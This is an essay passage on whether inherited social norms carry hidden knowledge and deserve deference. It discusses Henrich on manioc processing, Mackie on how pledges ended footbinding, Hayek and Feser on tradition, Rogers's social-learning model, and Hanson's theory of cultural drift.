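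The researchers found no evidence that older bow makers understood more, or that a few experts understood far more than everyone else. A commission on Hadza bows could learn a fair amount from interviews, but even the wisest maker could not tell it everything, and it would have to test the bows to learn the rest.

### The dispute over Henrich's thesis

Alexander concluded from Henrich's book that for nearly all of history "using reason would get you killed", and that successful cultures had therefore taught people not to question tradition. He had read the book because of a review on another blog, The Scholar's Stage, titled *Tradition is smarter than you are*.

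The writer Benjamin Ross Hoffman replied in *Reason isn't magic* with three objections. First, Africans who skipped the long processing might have chosen well, because they saved a great deal of labour and manioc fed people where other crops failed. Second, he thought the comparison was unfair. The people who brought manioc to Africa, and those who grew it there, were just trying to get by, and nobody should expect a day of untrained thought to match centuries of trial and error. Third, Alexander had picked a case in which the harm from a mistake is unusually hard to see. Reasoning has also prevented many deaths, which should be counted too.

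Hoffman's first argument is only partly convincing. People who eat convenience food today have usually heard that it is bad for them, but a mother in Mozambique who soaked her manioc for less time may not have known that this could damage her child's legs. His other two arguments seem right, and the third applies well beyond manioc. Writers who want to show that traditions contain hidden knowledge collect customs whose function scientists have discovered, and have little reason to list customs with no known function. A reformer therefore cannot use such a list, however long, to judge how likely the next unexplained custom is to be useful. The Fijian study provides better evidence, but it covers only one kind of food taboo in three villages.

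Alexander later published readers' objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). One noted that the Inuit often eat seal meat raw, although Henrich had written that they must cook it. Others questioned Henrich's claim that the Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire. One reader thought a colleague from central east Africa would say that everyone there knows cassava can make you sick. Most of these objections are minor or second-hand, and none affects the data from Fiji.

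Henrich's guesses about what a custom is for deserve more suspicion. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this made their choices random, so the caribou could not learn to avoid the hunters. To test this, someone would have to check that the cracks were random and that hunters who used the bones caught more than those who did not. Until then, the idea is no better supported than the wisdom that Burke's thinkers found in old prejudices.

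Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, sympathise with Henrich but complain that he never makes clear how selection works. Describing how practices become more or less common doesn't show that selection favours the ones that work, and only that kind of selection would put knowledge into them. They also doubt that human learning is as blind as the theory requires. A learner who tries to work out an expert's aim is already asking what the practice is for.

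Henrich now lists "lucky insights" and "hard-won experience" alongside mistakes as sources of new techniques, so the two sides differ mainly over how much each source contributes. Perhaps a Tukanoan woman noticed long ago that families who let the starch stand stayed healthy, and her descendants kept the step but forgot the reason. The practice would still hold knowledge that its present users cannot state, but that knowledge would have come from someone's reasoning, so Alexander could not set reason against tradition.

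### From poisons to morals

Scientists eventually explained the ash, the manioc and the fish taboos, and they have a good explanation of the temples. Other people can therefore sometimes discover why a practice works when its followers cannot. Researchers also improved on the manioc custom by introducing a "wetting method", in which villagers dampen the flour and spread it out so that the remaining cyanide escapes. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 68 to 94 per cent of households adopted it in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where konzo was a constant threat. In two villages in Mozambique, where new cases were rare, only 30 to 40 per cent did.

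These successes weaken the claim, at least for food, that no commission could reconstruct the knowledge in a tradition. But the explanations took a very long time, and the researchers usually had a living practice to study. If an earlier commission had asked cooks about the ash, heard that it was unnecessary and told them to leave it out, people would have developed pellagra long before anyone knew about niacin. That is a good reason to continue an unexplained practice while people investigate it, especially when stopping could do serious harm.

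The investigators also knew what to measure, such as milligrams of cyanide, poisonings or tonnes of rice, and nobody disputes that paralysed children are a bad result. The Fijian taboos resemble moral rules in that people believe anyone who breaks them will face social or supernatural punishment. But the taboos protect health, which almost everyone already values.

Norms about marriage are closer to the questions people would consider in a long reflection, and they too can have effects that nobody intended. *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that men's testosterone falls when they marry and again when their first child arrives, in societies that expect monogamy and some childcare from fathers. There is little sign of such a fall where men may take several wives. Laboratory studies link testosterone to risk-taking and mistrust,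 so monogamy may make men calmer without their knowing it. But societies with different marriage rules also differ in many other ways, so the norm may not explain the difference in testosterone. A defender of polygamy could also accept all the measurements and still think that adults should be free to marry as they like.

People can also easily credit a moral norm with some hidden benefit. One reader in Alexander's collection suggested that even pointless rules, such as the ban on wearing hats in church, are useful because they let a community show with little effort that it punishes rule-breakers. This may be true, but if such a benefit is enough, almost any norm would count as useful.

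Researchers could run a fair test of the village rule against selling land to outsiders by comparing villages with and without it over several bad harvests and counting the families who still had their land. If the rule made a large difference, it would hold knowledge about bad years, just as the manioc method holds knowledge about cyanide. But if a daughter wanted to sell her share and leave for the city, the village could learn from the count what her family might lose, but not whether the village has the right to stop her.

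## Whether survival shows that a norm is good

The fourth premise in the argument for undesigned change is that the norms that selection has kept are, on the whole, worth having. The manioc method fits this premise well because it helps prevent paralysis, which everyone wants to avoid. Many norms have no such obvious purpose, and an observer may know little about them except that they have lasted.

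A norm that has lasted may have any of four properties. It may be stable, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to drop it. It may help the people who follow it. It may help their group grow, prosper or outlast its rivals. And it may be good, meaning that people ought to follow it.

A norm often has one of these properties without the others. A bakers' guild that limits apprentices makes its masters richer while the town pays more for bread. A code that requires young men to fight to the death may save a tribe and kill the men who keep it. A people that enslaves its neighbours may prosper, but that doesn't make slavery good. A norm's survival is direct evidence only that it has been stable, and concluding more requires a further argument.

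### A custom that everyone would gladly replace

Two farmers, A and B, meet to trade every Monday, though Saturday would suit both better. The table shows what each gains, with A's gain first.

| | B comes on Monday | B comes on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| A comes on Monday | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A comes on Saturday | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both come on Monday, a farmer who switches alone finds nobody to trade with and gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because no player can do better by changing alone. Both coming on Saturday is also an equilibrium, and it is twice as good for each of them. If A thinks B will switch with probability p, coming on Saturday is worth 2p to A and coming on Monday is worth 1 − p. A should switch only if p is more than one third, and after years of Mondays p is close to zero.

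Copying successful neighbours doesn't help here. In Lansing and Kremer's model of Bali, farmers arrived at good timetables by imitating whoever had the best harvest. But the first farmer to try Saturday sells nothing, so nobody imitates him. Competition between villages might still help if a nearby village trades on Saturday and people can see that this is why it does better.

Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) gives a real example of the same problem. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, when the authorities moved everyone to the right at five o'clock one Sunday morning. Even if every Swede had agreed that the right was better, they could not have switched through separate choices. In Pakistan, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the instruction within two weeks after several serious accidents.

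### Foot-binding

Mackie argues that foot-binding in China was a convention of this kind, and a far more harmful one. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The aim was a foot four inches long. Binding crippled women and largely confined them to the house, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. The custom probably began around the imperial court about a thousand years ago and spread down through the classes. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the place.

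In Mackie's account, footbinding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many wives and concubines away from other men. Families of lower rank copied it so that their daughters could marry upwards. An ordinary man with one wife had little to gain from crippling her. But once men saw bound feet as a sign of a respectable bride, parents who didn't bind their daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese people thought binding useless but felt they had to conform.

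Imperial edicts against foot-binding failed in 1665 and again in 1847. Influential scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century, apparently without effect. It also conflicted with Chinese tradition itself, since Confucian teaching forbade mutilating the body. Someone using Hayek's immanent criticism, which judges one rule by its fit with the others, would have rejected foot-binding on that ground. But even a father who accepted this argument had a reason to bind his daughter's feet, because he still needed to marry her off.

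In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts and borrowed the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much as the one about daughters, because it provided husbands for the daughters whose feet were left unbound.

Some invented numbers show how a pledge can work. Let x be the share of other families in a town who have stopped binding feet. Suppose binding is worth 2x to a family and leaving feet natural is worth 5x − 1. When nobody has stopped, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −1, so no family stops alone. If a fifth of the families pledge to stop together, each gets 5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0, the same as before. If more than a fifth join, each member is better off than when everyone bound. But in a pledge group of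 a fifth, a member who secretly went back to binding would get 0.4, so the pledge has to be public and a family that breaks it has to lose its good name. When a third of families have stopped, binding and natural feet are worth the same, and above a third the remaining families do better if they stop too.

The campaigners also explained the harm binding did and told people that the rest of the world managed without it. If this lowers the value of binding to 2x − 0.5, the tipping point falls from a third of families to a sixth. The fifth of families who have already pledged are then enough to change the whole town.

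An Anti-Footbinding Society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie doubts that general modernisation was responsible, partly because other family customs changed more slowly. Parents still chose the partner for 54 per cent of city couples who married between 1900 and 1938.

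Hill Gates, whose unpublished research Mackie discusses, gave the societies less credit for ending footbinding. Almost no one in her survey remembered receiving direct propaganda against it. She found that binding was more common where girls could work with bound feet, such as by making textiles at home, and she thought it declined when cheap factory goods displaced that work. Mackie replies that the societies may have influenced the countryside indirectly, but Gates's evidence still makes it doubtful that pledges ended the custom everywhere. If she is right, binding lasted because households lost little by it while their daughters bore the pain, so its survival is no better evidence that it was good.

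Where the pledges worked, the end of footbinding was partly designed. The reformers chose a method and got the result they wanted, whereas Hayek's merchants broke custom to make a profit and had no plan for society. But the pledges were voluntary, and nobody directed the families who followed later. The new republic's 1912 ban succeeded in many places, though leading Chinese opinion had already turned against footbinding by then. This history is good evidence against leaving harmful norms to correct themselves, but it gives little support for having a central authority correct them, since the emperors had tried that twice and failed.

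Small assemblies have since done something similar. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had reinvented the pledge to end female genital cutting without knowing about his article. Nearby villages had deliberated for a time and then devised their own pledges.

Stable norms can also preserve false beliefs. Some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. Mackie calls such beliefs self-enforcing because people think they are too risky to test. A Tukanoan mother who follows every step of the manioc method is similarly cautious, but her caution protects her children. People inside a tradition may be unable to tell whether their caution protects them or only preserves a false belief.

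### Hayek's test of numbers

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), his last book, Hayek made growth in numbers the main test of a tradition's success. He argued that rules of property and trade spread because the groups that followed them could feed more people, and that the system of rules that keeps the most people alive will dominate.

Hayek did not claim that the traditions that survive are "necessarily 'good'", any more than he claimed that cockroaches, which have also survived for a long time, have moral value. He did not think population growth was good in any absolute sense. He allowed that some of the practices that helped groups grow may have involved infanticide or abandoning the old and sick.

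His actual argument for keeping the rules of the market needs only the modest moral assumption that nobody should want millions to starve. Billions of people are already alive, he says, and only a market order can feed most of them, so people have a duty to resist creeds that would destroy property and the other rules on which the market depends. Someone who accepts his economics should accept this conclusion, but it justifies keeping only the norms that the food supply needs. Foot-binding was not one of them, since China gave it up without losing its ability to feed itself.

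Hayek doesn't always keep to this modest argument. Later in the book he writes that there is "no real point in asking" whether actions that increase our numbers are really good, because people have never been able to choose their morals. That doesn't follow, because people can question a norm they didn't choose. Nobody chose foot-binding as a rule for the whole of China, but some parents still asked whether it was wrong.

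Hayek's best evidence comes from migration. He thought that what people do when they have a choice was the nearest thing to an objective test of civilisation, and he pointed to the millions who had left the countryside for shanty towns at the edges of growing cities. This is more convincing than a count of births, because migrants can compare two ways of life for themselves. But migrants, like the towns that envied the rich port, adopt a whole way of life at once, so their choice is weak evidence about any one norm. Migration also leaves out people who can't move, such as a six-year-old girl whose mother is about to bind her feet.

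The test of numbers also gives awkward results for the societies Hayek admired. He observed that no fairly wealthy group tends to grow rapidly in population, so poorer groups with very different norms may outnumber wealthy ones. This is a bigger problem for Hanson, who uses adaptiveness as a standard for judging norms, than for Hayek, who could appeal instead to the duty to prevent starvation.

### From what lasted to what is right

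In 1910, Bertrand Russell argued against evolutionary ethics that if whatever evolves is best, nobody has any reason to care which way evolution goes. Hayek quotes the objection and calls it a misunderstanding, because he does not claim that whatever evolves is best. This answers Russell, but the fourth premise depends on the claim that Hayek gives up.

Gray defends Hayek in a similar way in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*. Critics had complained that Hayek's ideas about spontaneous order and cultural evolution, taken together, seem to require "blind submission to the result of any unplanned social process". Gray replied that spontaneous order is a value-free notion, which explains how a pattern arises without implying that the pattern is good. He later became a critic of Hayek, but in this defence he already concedes the main point against the fourth premise. If the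 notion is value-free, the fact that a norm arose spontaneously is not by itself a reason to keep it.

Edward Feser (2003) also admits the gap in *Hayek on Tradition*, a long and sympathetic defence. He says that someone could agree about all the effects of a tradition and not care about them, and that Hayek's theory seems to have no answer. Feser fills the gap with Aristotle's ethics, in which morality rests on what human beings need to live well. Norms that recur in many successful societies probably reflect such needs. This is a reasonable addition, but it means that a norm is justified by helping people live well rather than by surviving. People with an account of living well can also use it to judge a norm directly, and anyone who did so would have condemned foot-binding long before it died out.

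Critics also doubt that selection between groups is strong enough to favour norms that disadvantage the individuals who follow them, such as courage in battle. Feser reports that David Ramsay Steele criticised Hayek on these grounds in 1987, and that Todd Zywicki defended Hayek in 2000 with newer biological work in favour of group selection. A group can sustain courage by shaming or punishing cowards, which makes Hayek's mechanism more plausible. But punishment, like esteem, can also sustain pointless or cruel norms, so a norm's survival is weaker evidence that it is good.

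A harmful norm can also spread along with a successful group, as foot-binding did while China's population grew to several hundred million. Feser allows for something like this when he says a useless norm may survive because it is linked to a useful one, as a useless gene can.

Harmful norms can also survive selection when the people they harm have no say. Harm tends to weaken a norm only if the people harmed can refuse to follow it, leave or decline to pass it on, or if it also harms others who can. Most women with bound feet still bound their daughters' feet because they wanted their daughters to marry well. Babies killed by their parents, in the practices Hayek mentions, had no influence on the norm.

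### Buchanan's case for choosing rules

James Buchanan, an American economist who shared Hayek's admiration for markets, thought that Hayek's worries about reform were sound but did not justify his trust in evolution. In a passage quoted by Reisman (2015), Buchanan says Hayek so distrusts deliberate reform that he "accepts uncritically the evolutionary alternative". Buchanan adds that reform may be difficult, but that this is "no argument that its alternative is ideal". According to *Buchanan, Hayek, and the Limits of Constitutional Ambitions*, he believed that people could and should choose a society's basic rules deliberately, in a suitably structured setting.

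Buchanan didn't want reformers to start with a blueprint for the good society. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, he defines an improvement largely by whether people could agree to it. This test works well for the two farmers, since both would agree to trade on Saturday without needing a theory of the good life. It works less well for slavery, because the masters would probably refuse to give up their slaves without payment. The result also depends on who takes part. Parents in the Chinese pledge societies agreed on their daughters' behalf to give up footbinding, but parents in earlier centuries had agreed to practise it.

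People often make new rules from old ones. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, recounts an argument about the American constitution between the judge Richard Posner and the economist Donald Boudreaux. Posner thought that Hayek's belief in spontaneous order was hard to reconcile with his admiration for a written plan of government that experts had drawn up. Boudreaux answered that the framers never tried to replace all existing law and had built on law that had evolved. Both points seem right, because the framers debated and chose, and they chose better for having inherited so much to choose from. Their example supports reflection that starts from existing norms.

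### Tradition as a presumption

Feser offers the strongest defence of the link between survival and worth, because he claims only that a norm's survival creates a presumption in its favour. Biologists who find an unfamiliar organ in an animal assume that it probably does something, though they may be wrong. Feser thinks people should likewise presume that old norms do some good, and should expect anyone who wants to abolish one to show that it doesn't.

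This also answers the complaint that Hayek can only advise people to wait and see. Feser says that nobody needs to ship squirrels to Antarctica to predict that they will die there, because people have watched squirrels living elsewhere. Similarly, people who have seen a tradition at work can often judge which changes would damage it. Steele had asked why anyone should appeal to a norm's age once its function is known. Feser replies that norms whose function is known give people a reason to be careful with norms whose function is not. That is fair up to a point, but Hoffman's objection to lists of clever customs applies here too, because the successes people understand are a poor sample of all old norms.

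Feser's presumption is also much harder to rebut in practice than he suggests. He says it is "hardly possible to prove that a rule has no function", and concludes that reformers can challenge a rule only by showing that it conflicts with a better-established one. But a norm can have a function and still do more harm than good. Foot-binding helped parents by showing that their daughter came from a respectable family, but that did not justify injuring her. A real presumption has to give way to evidence of serious harm as well as to evidence of inconsistency.

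Feser, for example, argues that the taboo on homosexuality helps to protect marriage, because approval of sex without any link to children would gradually weaken men's commitment to their families. He admits that this is controversial, but thinks a plausible story combined with the presumption in favour of tradition is enough to put the burden of proof on reformers. But plausible stories are easy to invent, and the taboo harms gay people until someone disproves the story. Dozens of countries have since introduced same-sex marriage, so researchers can compare marriage and divorce before and after. Those comparisons should count for far more than the age of the taboo.

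Feser gives most weight to norms that have appeared in nearly every society, such as rules against murder, theft and lying. Foot-binding fails this test because it was largely confined to China. But slavery meets it fairly well, since it existed in many successful ancient societies. Feser says that its abolition in the West grew out of older Western ideas about liberty and property. That may explain how people came to reject slavery, but for thousands of years before then, a presumption in favour of common and long-lasting norms would have supported slavery.

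### Keeping valuable things because they exist

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping things of value even when something of greater value could replace them. This kind of conservatism involves no claim about hidden knowledge. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, Cohen did not regard the bias as absolute.

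Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to make a finer statue of Eve. On Cohen's view he should have kept the *David*, because people should value the particular thing and not only the amount of beauty in it. Cohen also thought that things can matter because of their relation to a person, so a woman may keep her wedding dress even if she could buy a better one. People may replace something if the gain is large enough, but they should still regret the loss.

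Philosophers disagree about why this seems right. Pugh and colleagues think shared history is much of the reason, since people would mind less if Michelangelo destroyed a statue he had finished that morning. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, attributes it to the pain of losing things that have become part of people's lives. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want the best overall results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. None of these explanations requires an old thing to contain wisdom.

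If a computer could schedule planting as well as the priests and farmers of the Balinese water temples do, the argument from knowledge would give no reason to keep the temples. Cohen could still say that they were worth keeping, even if we knew everything they do and could replace them with something slightly better.

Cohen's view cannot support the fourth premise, though, because it applies only to things that already have value. Someone has to decide that the temples are valuable and foot-binding is not before applying the bias. The view also gives no special reason to favour undesigned change. Cohen would regret the loss of a tradition whether a commission abolished it or young people drifted away to the city, and he might well support a deliberate effort to save it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, notes that Cohen declined to say how much weight this truth should have when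 it conflicts with others, so it is hard to say which changes his view would allow a long reflection to make.

### How much weight survival deserves

With the survival rates invented earlier to test Burke's argument, a norm that began with even odds of being good and lasted ten generations was about 75 per cent likely to be good. If half of the bad norms burden people who cannot resist them, and these last as well as good norms do, that figure falls to about 60 per cent. It would return to about 75 per cent if an investigator found that the people burdened by a particular norm had been able to drop it. If they had been powerless, the figure would be 50 per cent, and the norm's age would be no evidence in its favour.

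The fourth premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A norm probably does some good for the people who follow it if many separate communities have kept it for a long time, people had real alternatives, and the people it burdened could refuse, leave or change it. This also assumes that life now is not too different from life during that time. Even then, the norm may harm outsiders, so someone still has to ask how it affects them.

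A presumption of this strength is a good reason not to discard old norms all at once. If a convened body discarded twenty unexplained norms, each with a 60 per cent chance of being good, it would on average lose twelve good norms to remove eight bad ones. The presumption is a much weaker objection to a body that examines norms one at a time, because what the body learns may change the odds a great deal. It does not apply to questions on which there is no tradition, such as whether to send probes that nobody can call back.

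A commission reviewing the village's ban on selling land to outsiders could ask whether the poorer families had ever been free to drop it. If they had been, and had chosen to keep it after several bad harvests, their choice would be a much better reason to leave the ban alone than its age. If three landowning families had always made that decision, the commission would have to judge the ban by its effects.

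## What happens to tradition when its environment changes

The argument for undesigned change has as its last premise that the conditions that made selection work still hold. This premise can fail because life has changed and old norms no longer suit it, or because the process that would replace those norms has weakened. For example, once young villagers work in a factory, the village rule against selling land to outsiders may only stop them from raising money for a house in town. Adaptive lag is the gap between the norms people hold and the norms that would suit their present conditions.

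### How copying falls behind

The anthropologist Rogers (1988) studied this problem in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* using an imaginary species called the snerdwump, drawing on ideas Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1985. In a simplified version of his model, only one behaviour works in the current environment. In each generation, a share L of people work out the right behaviour for themselves, and everyone else copies a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability u, making all the old behaviour wrong.

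Let q be the share of people who behave rightly, averaged over many generations. A copier is right only if the person they copied was right and nothing has changed since, which has probability (1 − u)q. So

q = L + (1 − L)(1 − u)q

and solving for q gives

q = L / (L + u − Lu)

If 5 per cent of people learn for themselves, the results are:

| Chance of change per generation (u) | Copiers who are right | All people who are right |
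|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 84% |
| 5% | 49% | 51% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |

If a generation lasts 25 years, a 1 per cent chance of environmental change per generation means a change about every 2,500 years, and a 20 per cent chance means one about every 125 years. Following tradition works well at the slower rate and badly at the faster one, even though people copy equally faithfully in both cases.

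Recovery from a change is slow, which these averages don't show. In the generation that meets a change, only the 5 per cent who learn afresh behave correctly. Some of the next generation copy them, and the share rises to just under 10 per cent. It takes 14 generations, or about 350 years, for the share to pass one half. If changes come every 125 years, the next one usually arrives long before then.

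Rogers expected tradition to serve some purposes much better than others. For the Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay, food supplies may change so quickly that the last generation's choices of what to pursue are little help. Hunting techniques stay useful for longer and are hard to discover alone. Norms probably differ in the same way. Promise-keeping still solves a problem that strangers face when they make a bargain, but rules about land, inheritance and the age of marriage depend on how people earn a living, which has changed enormously in two centuries. So the premise may hold for some norms but not for others.

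The model probably overstates how quickly norms adjust. Rogers warned that it was a poor guide to social behaviour, because the success of such behaviour depends on what other people do. A forager who discovers a new food can eat it whatever others do, but a convention such as foot-binding can persist even when everyone knows what would be better.

### Why plain copying leaves people no better off

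Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without raising its average success. Suppose behaving rightly earns 100 points, behaving wrongly earns none, and learning the right behaviour for oneself uses up 40. Anyone who learns this way ends up with 60, whatever others do.

When u is 20 per cent, the first person to copy in a population of learners averages 80, because copying takes nothing off the payoff and the copied behaviour is out of date only one time in five. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old, and their average falls. Copying stops spreading when 62.5 per cent of people copy, because copiers then average 60, the same as learners. Everyone ends up with the same average as if nobody had copied.

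If u is only 1 per cent, copying spreads until 98.5 per cent of people do it, and the average is again 60. In this model, a stable environment makes people rely on tradition more without making tradition more reliable. But if u then rose to 20 per cent and people went on copying as much as before, copiers would end up right only about 6 per cent of the time.

Human culture has obviously done better than this, and Rogers asked what his model had left out. Nobody in the model prefers to copy successful people or useful practices, improves on what they copy, or considers how good the available information is when deciding whether to copy.

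Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed one solution, in which people copy first and learn for themselves only if the result disappoints them. Suppose everyone does this, checking the result doesn't reduce their payoff, and u is 20 per cent. Four people in five copy something that still works and get 100. The fifth loses 40 by relearning and gets 60. The average is 92, far above what people get if they only copy or only learn for themselves. If people also improve a little on what they copy, as the students with the wheel did, the gains build up over generations. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* goes further and explains culture as an adaptation to a changing climate, since traditions can respond as the environment varies over time and from place to place.

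All this depends on people noticing that something has failed. A forager who eats a bad berry finds out by evening, but the harm from badly processed manioc can stay hidden for years. When nobody can detect the failure, a critical copier behaves just like a plain one, and Rogers's result applies again.

### Climate and attachment to tradition

Models of this kind predict that people will value tradition less if their ancestors' surroundings changed a lot from one generation to the next. The economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this with temperature records reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and similar sources. They divided the years 500 to 1900 into twenty-year generations and calculated how much the average temperature varied between generations in each part of the world. They matched each place to the ethnic groups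 that used to live there, and used the languages people speak today to estimate the ancestry of each country's population.

The researchers measured attachment to tradition with the World Values Survey, in which respondents rate how closely they resemble a person who thinks it important to follow the customs handed down by religion or family. They coded the answers from 1 to 6 and compared 74 countries, allowing for income, distance from the equator and historical development. One standard deviation more climatic instability was associated with an average answer 0.20 points lower, which is 36 per cent of a standard deviation of the country averages. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was smaller, at about 0.08 points, or 5 per cent of a standard deviation of individual answers.

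Old patterns also seemed to fade faster where ancestral climates had varied more. The share of women in the labour force in 1970 predicted the share in 2012 well in countries with the most stable ancestral climates, but did not predict it in those with the least stable.

Some of the supporting evidence is in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication with the same main title, compared the original article with its computer code and counted 26 mistakes. After they corrected those they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates they examined were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates concerned whether immigrants' descendants and Indigenous Americans kept up ancestral languages and married within their group. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that most of the supposed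 mistakes were sensible decisions about whom to include, and that their conclusions hold under the alternatives. They acknowledged that some estimates for Indigenous Americans weaken considerably when they exclude everyone outside metropolitan areas.

Bertoli and colleagues did not re-run the comparison between countries, so the main finding about attitudes stands. But a comparison of 74 countries can only be suggestive because countries differ in so many ways, and the much smaller difference within countries is probably more reliable.

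The survey also measures how much people value tradition, which may have little to do with whether their traditions still work. If the finding is right, the weather that people's ancestors experienced centuries ago still affects how much they care about custom, so their trust in tradition is partly inherited and may itself be out of date.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson, who rejected the long reflection in 2021, has since come to think that the undesigned process is also failing. He uses the term "cultural drift" for the way norms change when selection no longer keeps them adaptive. He calls a norm adaptive, roughly, if it helps the people who hold it to survive and leave descendants who also hold it.

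Hanson distinguishes practices that people can easily vary on their own from norms that a whole group has to share. A firm can try a new way of packing boxes, and others will copy it if it saves money. Hanson thinks this kind of evolution is working very well, with record rates of innovation in technology and business. But no one person can try a different norm about marriage or status, because the effects depend on what everyone else expects. He thinks such norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete.

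In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him, quotes at length, Hanson says this process needs enough variety among cultures and enough selection, relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast norms drift for internal reasons. Some invented numbers show how these conditions fit together. Suppose many cultures each have a good or a bad version of some norm. In each generation, 8 per cent of the cultures with the bad version copy a more successful neighbour or lose their place to one. Meanwhile a changing environment spoils 1 per cent of the good norms, and people abandon another 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The share of good norms, g, settles where gains equal losses:

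8% × (1 − g) = 2% × g

The share of norms that are good is 80 per cent. If selection corrects only 2 per cent of the bad norms in each generation, while environmental change and internal drift each spoil 4 per cent of the good ones, that share eventually falls to 20 per cent. Variety among cultures matters because a culture can copy a better norm only from a culture that has one.

Hanson argues that all four conditions have worsened over the past few centuries:

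- **Variety.** Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites.
- **Selection.** Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.
- **Environmental change.** The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and ways of life change with it.
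- **Internal drift.** People admire activists who win large changes in norms, and most of these changes have little to do with adaptive pressure.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds a reason norms might drift faster in a changing world. Specific rules go out of date quickly, so people come to rely on more abstract goals, which are harder to copy accurately. A child in the village can learn "never sell land to an outsider" exactly. A child who has to learn "look after the village" must infer what it means from what adults do, and each child will infer something slightly different. These errors might cancel out if people learned from many separate examples, but Hanson thinks they often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events. Oakeshott had the opposite worry, that ideals would make a morality rigid. Whether an ideal causes rigidity or drift may depend on whether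 anyone has written it down and has the authority to interpret it.

The claims about selection and environmental change are the most convincing. Famine and conquest are much less likely to destroy a society than they were in 1500, though this is also among the best things that have happened to humanity. The claim about variety is more doubtful. The countries Giuliano and Nunn studied still differ in their attachment to tradition and in practices such as polygamy and cousin marriage, and Hanson's point is mainly about elites, who are a minority.

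Without estimates of how fast norms drifted in peasant villages and how strongly selection corrected them, nobody can say whether the process has moved from 80 per cent to 20 or from 40 to 35. Some lag is normal in any case. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, argue that mismatches between inherited traits and new conditions set cultural evolution in motion throughout human history. Hanson therefore needs to show that societies have become worse at correcting such mismatches.

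### What reason can see

Hanson's essay *Reason's Overreach* explains why he doesn't expect deliberate reform to do what selection used to do. People learn best about decisions that many people make often and whose results are easy to see. Someone choosing a bakery can taste the bread the same day and ask a hundred neighbours what they think. It is much harder to learn whether a society should expect young people to spend their twenties in education, because there are few societies to compare and the results take generations to appear.

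To judge whether a shared norm is adaptive, a reformer has to see how the norm affects what people expect of each other, how a new norm would change those expectations, and how that change would affect the group's long-term prospects. Each step becomes harder as the group gets larger and the effects get slower. Reasoning is therefore least reliable when applied to the basic norms of the largest cultures, and reformers have increasingly focused on those norms over the past three centuries.

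Hanson suggests several explanations for their confidence. They may not notice how little data they have, or they may expect to spot and correct failures easily. His best guess is that they ask whether a reform would reduce suffering or make people happier, and either assume that it will also be adaptive or don't much care whether it is.

This is close to Hayek's complaint about constructivism, but Hanson cannot offer Hayek's remedy of trusting what has evolved, because he thinks evolution has gone wrong. His argument that selection between cultures matters most rests partly on an analogy. He argues that innovation is faster overall where species or corporate cultures are small and numerous, even though each small unit has fewer places for an innovation to begin. He says there are good data for both, but he only presumes that the same is true of whole societies. If he is wrong about societies,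 their growing size matters much less.

### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example is fertility. In a 2024 talk quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he interprets falling birth rates as a sign that the world's main culture is becoming less adaptive. He expects population to fall, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and Mennonites, to gradually take over. He says the numbers of both groups double every twenty years.

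A group of half a million that doubled every twenty years would number about 500 million after two centuries and 16 billion after three. The calculation assumes that, for longer than most countries have existed, the group's birth rate never falls, few of its children leave, and its way of life works as well for billions as for a small minority surrounded by a rich industrial society.

The example fits his theory fairly well in other respects. A couple can decide how many children to have, but only within a society that has settled how long education lasts, what a good parent spends and when people earn respect. Nobody made these arrangements to lower the birth rate. Low fertility can also go unnoticed for decades, because the population keeps growing while the large generations born earlier are still alive.

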